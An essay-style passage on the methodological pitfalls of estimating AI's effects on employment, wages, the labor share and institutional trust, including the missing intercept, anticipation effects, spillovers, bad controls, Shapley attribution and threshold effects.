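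Average trust is a poor measure of people's influence over institutions. Whether trust still depends on how institutions behave is more informative. Suppose 60% of people trust an honest government and 30% trust a corrupt one. If AI-made fakes leave people unable to tell the two apart, 45% might trust each. With equal numbers of honest and corrupt governments, average trust would be 45% both before and after, but politicians would have lost a reason to stay honest. Researchers could look for this effect by repeating the test that Guriev and colleagues ran on corruption cases. If AI is weakening people's influence over their governments in this way, proven corruption should damage trust less than it used to, and a good record should do less to restore it.

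## From group differences to an economy-wide share

Most of the estimates so far compare groups inside one economy. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effects of recessions and inflation, but it also removes any effect AI has on both. For example, if AI makes software cheaper and people spend the savings in restaurants, cooks and programmers may both benefit. A boom in data centers can raise interest rates for every borrower, and workers in all kinds of jobs may stop asking for raises because they fear AI will replace them.

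Economists call the part that drops out the missing intercept. Benjamin Moll, in *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, explains it with an equation for government spending that works equally well for AI:

yᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + γXₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the outcome for group i in year t, xᵢₜ is that group's own use of AI, and Xₜ is average use across all groups. The coefficient β is the effect of a group's own use, and γ is the effect on each group of everyone's use. Averaging over the groups gives the national effect:

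ΔY = (β + γ)ΔX

An exposure study estimates only β. Its constant for each month absorbs γXₜ, because average AI use in a given month is the same number for every group.

In this invented example, half of all workers are in exposed jobs, and AI's effect on employment is four percentage points worse there than elsewhere.

| Effect of AI on employment | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Measured gap | National effect |
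|---|---|---|---|---|
| National gain | +1% | +5% | −4 points | +3% |
| No national change | −2% | +2% | −4 points | 0% |
| National loss | −5% | −1% | −4 points | −3% |

A researcher would get the same estimate in all three economies. A larger sample would let the researcher measure the four points more precisely but would not help tell the economies apart.

Multiplying the gap by the share of workers in exposed jobs gives the national loss only if AI has no effect on the other jobs. AI affects those jobs in every row of the table, so the 2% loss calculated this way is wrong. The well-known claim that Chinese imports explained a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment came from scaling up a regional comparison in the same way. Moll points out that this step requires strong assumptions.

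The missing part can be large. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) describes a simple economy in which an extra dollar of government spending in one state raises that state's output by a dollar relative to the others. But the central bank responds by raising interest rates, which lowers output in every state. The national gain could be anything from a dollar to nothing, but comparing states would give an estimate of a dollar in every case.

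### A rough bound from young workers' pay

A measured gap can still provide a rough estimate of how much one group's losses could have contributed to a national trend. The 19% employment shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs is a good gap to use because it is one of the largest reported. Its effect on the labor share depends on those workers' share of the country's total pay.

No published figure covers exactly that age group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Age of reference person*, households headed by someone under 25 received 2.7% of all wages and salaries in 2022. This leaves out young people who live with their parents. The bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) lists 9.5 million full-time workers aged 20 to 24, with median pay of $802 a week, and 122.2 million of all ages, with a median of $1,232. Multiplying the number of workers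 by median pay for each group puts the younger workers' share of full-time pay at about 5.0%. That is probably too high, since very high salaries raise total pay without raising the median, and few people under 25 earn them.

The calculation below uses both pay shares. It assumes that exposed jobs' share of young workers' pay equals their share of young workers' employment in the payroll data, which was 57%.

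| | Lower pay share | Higher pay share |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers' share of all pay | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Share of all pay going to young workers in exposed jobs | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Pay lost if employment is 19% lower | 0.29% | 0.54% |
| Effect on a labor share of 53% | −0.15 points | −0.29 points |

The labor share fell by about nine percentage points between late 1999 and mid-2026, so the larger estimate is about 3% of that decline. The fall since ChatGPT's launch is harder to measure. The annual series fell by 0.6 points from 2022 to 2024, and the quarterly series fell by about one point during 2026. If the total fall since late 2022 is 1.5 points, which is an assumption and not a published figure, lost employment among young people could explain between a tenth and a fifth of it.

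For this one group, the calculation uses assumptions that favor a large AI effect. It attributes the whole shortfall to AI and assumes that firms produced just as much without the missing workers and kept those workers' pay as profit. It also assumes that the young people who missed out on these jobs earned nothing elsewhere, although total employment in their age group fell by only 2%. The 57% figure is probably too high, because exposed jobs are overrepresented in the payroll sample. However, exposed jobs may pay young people more than other jobs do, and accounting for that would raise the estimate.

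The calculation leaves out all workers over 25 and any effect common to the groups being compared, so it does not bound AI's total effect on the labor share. If AI held everyone's pay 1% below what it would otherwise be, with output unchanged, the labor share would be about half a percentage point lower. That is more than the whole estimated loss from young workers, but a comparison of exposed and other jobs would not detect it. Even the Danish null result is consistent with a loss about as large as the one in the table. It rules out only average effects above 2% in occupations that receive 20% of all pay, so a loss of up to 0.4% of the national pay bill (2% of 20%) remains possible.

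### Acting before the technology works

Employers and students respond to what they expect AI to do, so a baseline taken just before AI arrives can already include some of its effect. Suppose employment in exposed jobs would have stayed at 100 without AI. Employers who expect a new tool cut it to 97 the year before the tool arrives, and to 95 the year after. A researcher who measures from the arrival finds a loss of two, when the true loss is five. The earlier fall also looks like a failed placebo test, so a careful researcher might conclude that something other than AI was reducing employment.

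Anticipation is a particular problem for studies of AI agents. Someone who treats the agents of 2025 as the start of AI would use 2024 as the baseline, but by then employers had been hearing for two years that agents were coming.

Workers expect much larger effects from AI than have been measured so far. Hartley and colleagues found in a survey that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, and this also holds for people who use AI at work. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

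Students' reactions take longer to appear. Someone who gave up on computer science in 2023 is missing from the supply of young programmers in 2026 or 2027. In the data, this looks the same as a firm deciding not to hire a programmer, but fewer applicants should push starting salaries up, while fewer vacancies should push them down. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and the starting pay of young hires. Applicants and vacancies could both be falling, or employers may be slow to change salaries. The economists mention a smaller supply of entrants as one possible reason why young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time after ChatGPT's launch.

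If students avoid programming because of a mistaken expectation, later students can still enter the field. A researcher who sees only falling employment can't distinguish this reversible decline from software permanently replacing people.

### Spillovers between groups

Yakup Kutsal Koca notes in research on language models and wages that people who leave exposed jobs increase competition for people whose own work AI hardly affects. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Truth on the Market, 2025) corrects for such spillovers by adding AI's effect on the comparison group to the measured gap, which gives the effect on the exposed group.

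Suppose AI lowers pay by 4% in exposed jobs, and the people who leave those jobs push pay down by 3% in other jobs. The measured gap between the two groups is only one percentage point, and adding back the 3% gives the true loss of 4% in exposed jobs. Employment comparisons have the opposite bias, as with young workers in the payroll data, so the same movement of workers can make AI's harm look too small in pay data and too large in employment data.

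How much of this happens depends on how easily people change occupations. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, work out the relationship in a simplified version of their model. When AI lowers the cost of what an occupation produces, the occupation's relative wage changes in proportion to the relative fall in cost. The ratio between the two is

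(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)

Here σ measures how readily employers swap workers for machines, ψ how strongly demand grows when the occupation's output becomes cheaper, and κ how easily workers move between occupations. The values in this table are invented, and costs fall by 10% in each row.

| σ | ψ | κ | Ratio | Change in relative wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −5% |
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 0.1 | −1% |
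| 3 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | +5% |

The first two rows differ only in how easily workers move. A small wage gap can therefore mean that workers were able to leave, even if AI had a large effect. In the third row, cheaper output attracts so many customers that the exposed workers gain. When Carpena and Galle apply their full model to language models, it predicts that many people change occupations and that relative wages change less. The payroll data look similar so far, with a large gap in employment and hardly any in base pay.

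### Controlling for something AI has changed

Controlling for a rival cause biases the estimate of AI's effect if that cause is itself partly an effect of AI. Economists call such a variable a bad control. Market concentration is a likely example, given the evidence that large firms gained most from machine learning in the 2010s.

In a hypothetical industry, AI lowers the labor share by three percentage points. One point comes from software taking over employees' work. The other two come from AI helping the largest firm win customers, because that firm spends a smaller share of its revenue on pay than its competitors do. A researcher who controls for the industry's current concentration would find only the one-point effect and attribute the other two points to concentration, even though AI caused that increase in concentration.

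The error can even reverse the sign of AI's estimated effect. Holding concentration constant means comparing the AI-using industry with one that became equally concentrated without AI, perhaps through mergers. Suppose that concentration lowers the labor share in the comparison industry by the same two points, and that staff cuts at the merged firms lower it by another 1.5. The comparison industry's labor share then falls by 3.5 points and the AI-using industry's by 3, so AI appears to have raised the labor share by half a point.

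A safer control is concentration measured before generative AI, such as in 2019, because generative AI can't have changed it. But if the researcher also counts the machine learning of the 2010s as AI, then AI had already affected the 2019 figure in part, and the researcher has to use an earlier year.

The payroll study's control for education has a different problem. It uses each occupation's share of college graduates in 2017, which generative AI cannot have affected, but that share may partly measure how well AI can do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues built a separate index of how much each occupation depends on knowledge that people can write down and teach. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that scored high on the index, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for education. The two measures overlap too much for these data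 to separate them.

### Why shares of blame may not add up

If AI does more harm where a few platforms already dominate, some of the harm requires both AI and that dominance, so it can't be assigned to either alone. The kind of percentage people often want, such as "AI caused 30% of the decline", only makes sense if each cause accounts for a separate part of the total.

Suppose dominant platforms on their own would lower trust in the news by two points, and AI on its own would lower it by one. Together they lower it by six, perhaps because the platforms spread AI-made fakes to millions of people. Three of the six points exist only because both causes are present. How much of the total AI gets depends on who receives those three points:

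| Order of counting | AI | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms first, then AI | 4 | 2 |
| AI first, then platforms | 1 | 5 |
| Average of both orders | 2.5 | 3.5 |

AI's share of the decline is 67%, 17% or 42% on the same facts, depending on whether the joint effect of AI and platforms is assigned to AI, assigned to platforms or split equally. Counting platforms first seems natural because they came first, and it assigns the whole joint effect to AI, for a total of four points. The usual definition of AI's contribution, the actual outcome minus the outcome without AI, also gives four points. But the same calculation for platforms gives five, and the two contributions add up to nine points, or 150% of the decline, because both include the joint effect.

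The last row uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. The shares add up to the total, and nobody has to choose an order.

The rule doesn't specify what counts as one cause. Suppose the platforms' dominance consists of two parts, control of search and control of social media, and neither has any effect without the other. If they are listed separately, the three causes can be ordered in six ways. AI adds four points in the two orders where it comes last and one point in the other four, so its average drops from 2.5 to 2. The share attributed to AI falls from 42% to 33%, even though only the list of causes has changed.

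Shapley values also need an estimate for every combination of causes, including a world with today's AI and no dominant platforms, which nobody has observed. Shapley values don't predict the result of any policy either. In the example, removing AI would restore four points of trust, breaking up the platforms would restore five, and no available action would restore 2.5. For most decisions, it is more useful to know what removing each cause would achieve than its share of the total effect.

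### Adding up from tasks to national totals

Comparisons between groups can't measure the national effect, so economists estimate it with models. The simplest kind multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, and that costs on the tasks where it was used would fall by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over a decade. If firms used AI for all the exposed tasks, the same calculation would give nearly 3%.

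Other forecasts are much higher. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani that AI could raise annual world output by 7% over ten years. It also describes calculations in which current tools save about 25% of labor costs, rising to 40% as they improve. The results depend on how fast firms adopt AI. They also depend on whether the savings increase output or only move income from one party to another, which is the important question for the labor share.

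More elaborate models allow workers to change jobs and prices to adjust. Carpena and Galle calculate that language models would raise total real income by 8.7%, half of it from longer hours and higher employment. Every occupation gains, though administrative workers are among those who gain least. They note that it was too early to estimate the model's key quantities from the effects of language models themselves. Their simulations also show how the labor share could fall without harm to workers. If demand for an occupation's output grows enough to push up its wages, employers respond by using more machines, so workers earn more but receive a smaller percentage of the total.

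One added assumption can remove almost all of a model's estimated effect. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models AI as making tasks easier, as well as automating them or speeding them up. With moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28% if every worker adopts AI. The gain shrinks to 0.3% when the model includes an adoption cost that, based on current AI use, is higher for less skilled workers. The effect on inequality shrinks less. The ratio of 90th to 10th percentile wages falls by 24% without adoption costs and by 15% with them.

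Huang combines a model with the comparison of US commuting zones. The model exactly reproduces the relative losses in zones with more AI, yet its main version implies that AI raised employment and wages nationally. In that version, one additional AI-using firm per thousand raises the share of people with a job by 0.14 percentage points and wages by 0.99%. The extra national income benefits everyone, in all zones alike, so comparing zones cannot detect the benefit.

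Whether Huang's national result is positive or negative depends on how much money AI saves. When AI saves little, it replaces workers without making the country much richer. The main version assumes savings of 27%, the average from two experiments with generative AI, although the regional data end in 2021. Across plausible savings of up to 30%, the effect on employment ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points and the effect on wages from −0.8% to +1%.

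Even the favorable version is not clearly good news about influence, because workers' share of income falls. Wages rise by 1%, while non-labor income, which includes profits, rises by about 30%. One more firm in a thousand using AI also raises output by more than 5%, which is another sign that the regional estimates are too large.

Some economists try to recover the missing intercept with fewer assumptions. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf 2023) shows that when extra private spending affects the economy in the same way as government spending, economists can estimate the intercept from past evidence on government spending. AI changes how firms produce things as well as how much people spend, so this approach wouldn't capture all of its effects. Matthes and colleagues combine regional estimates with the way regional economies move together over time. One application of their method revealed little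 about the national effect, while another, with far more detailed data, found large effects of stock market wealth on employment. Government spending and share prices have risen and fallen many times, so the method has variation to work with, but AI use has mostly risen, and only for a few years.

National statistics may have begun to show some of the effects that comparisons between groups miss. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) initially saw no sign of AI in the aggregate figures but concluded in March, after a large upward revision, that they were showing signs of productivity gains. Attributing those gains to AI still requires an estimate of what productivity would have been without it.

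### Small effects and later thresholds

Suppose 100 dockworkers run a port, and machines gradually take over the work of 90. The port now spends much less on wages, but the ten remaining workers can still close it by striking, and they may be able to demand higher pay than before. When machines take over the last ten jobs, the workers lose the power to close the port all at once. A researcher who studied only the first 90 jobs would have found falling total wages and no loss of bargaining power, and would have been wrong to expect the same from the last ten.

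The theory of gradual disempowerment may imply such a threshold, since it depends on institutions no longer needing people. People who expect the threshold and people who think institutions will always need people both predict little loss of influence at today's level of automation. A small effect today therefore doesn't favor either view, and supporters of the theory can't cite it as a sign that a collapse is coming.

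Projecting from small effects can also make the future look too bleak. In Huang's model, AI that saves little money reduces employment, while AI that saves more increases it. But the model assumes that AI cannot do a large part of the work. Althoff and Reichardt's model similarly assumes that people spend all their time on tasks AI cannot take over. Both models can describe an economy with much better AI than today's, but not one in which AI can do everything people can.

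A claim about a threshold becomes testable if its supporters say roughly where the threshold lies and what should change before that point. At the port, the success of strikes would be a poor warning sign, because every strike would work until the last jobs had gone. The number of jobs that still need a person would be a better sign, because it would fall from 100 to ten before any strike failed.
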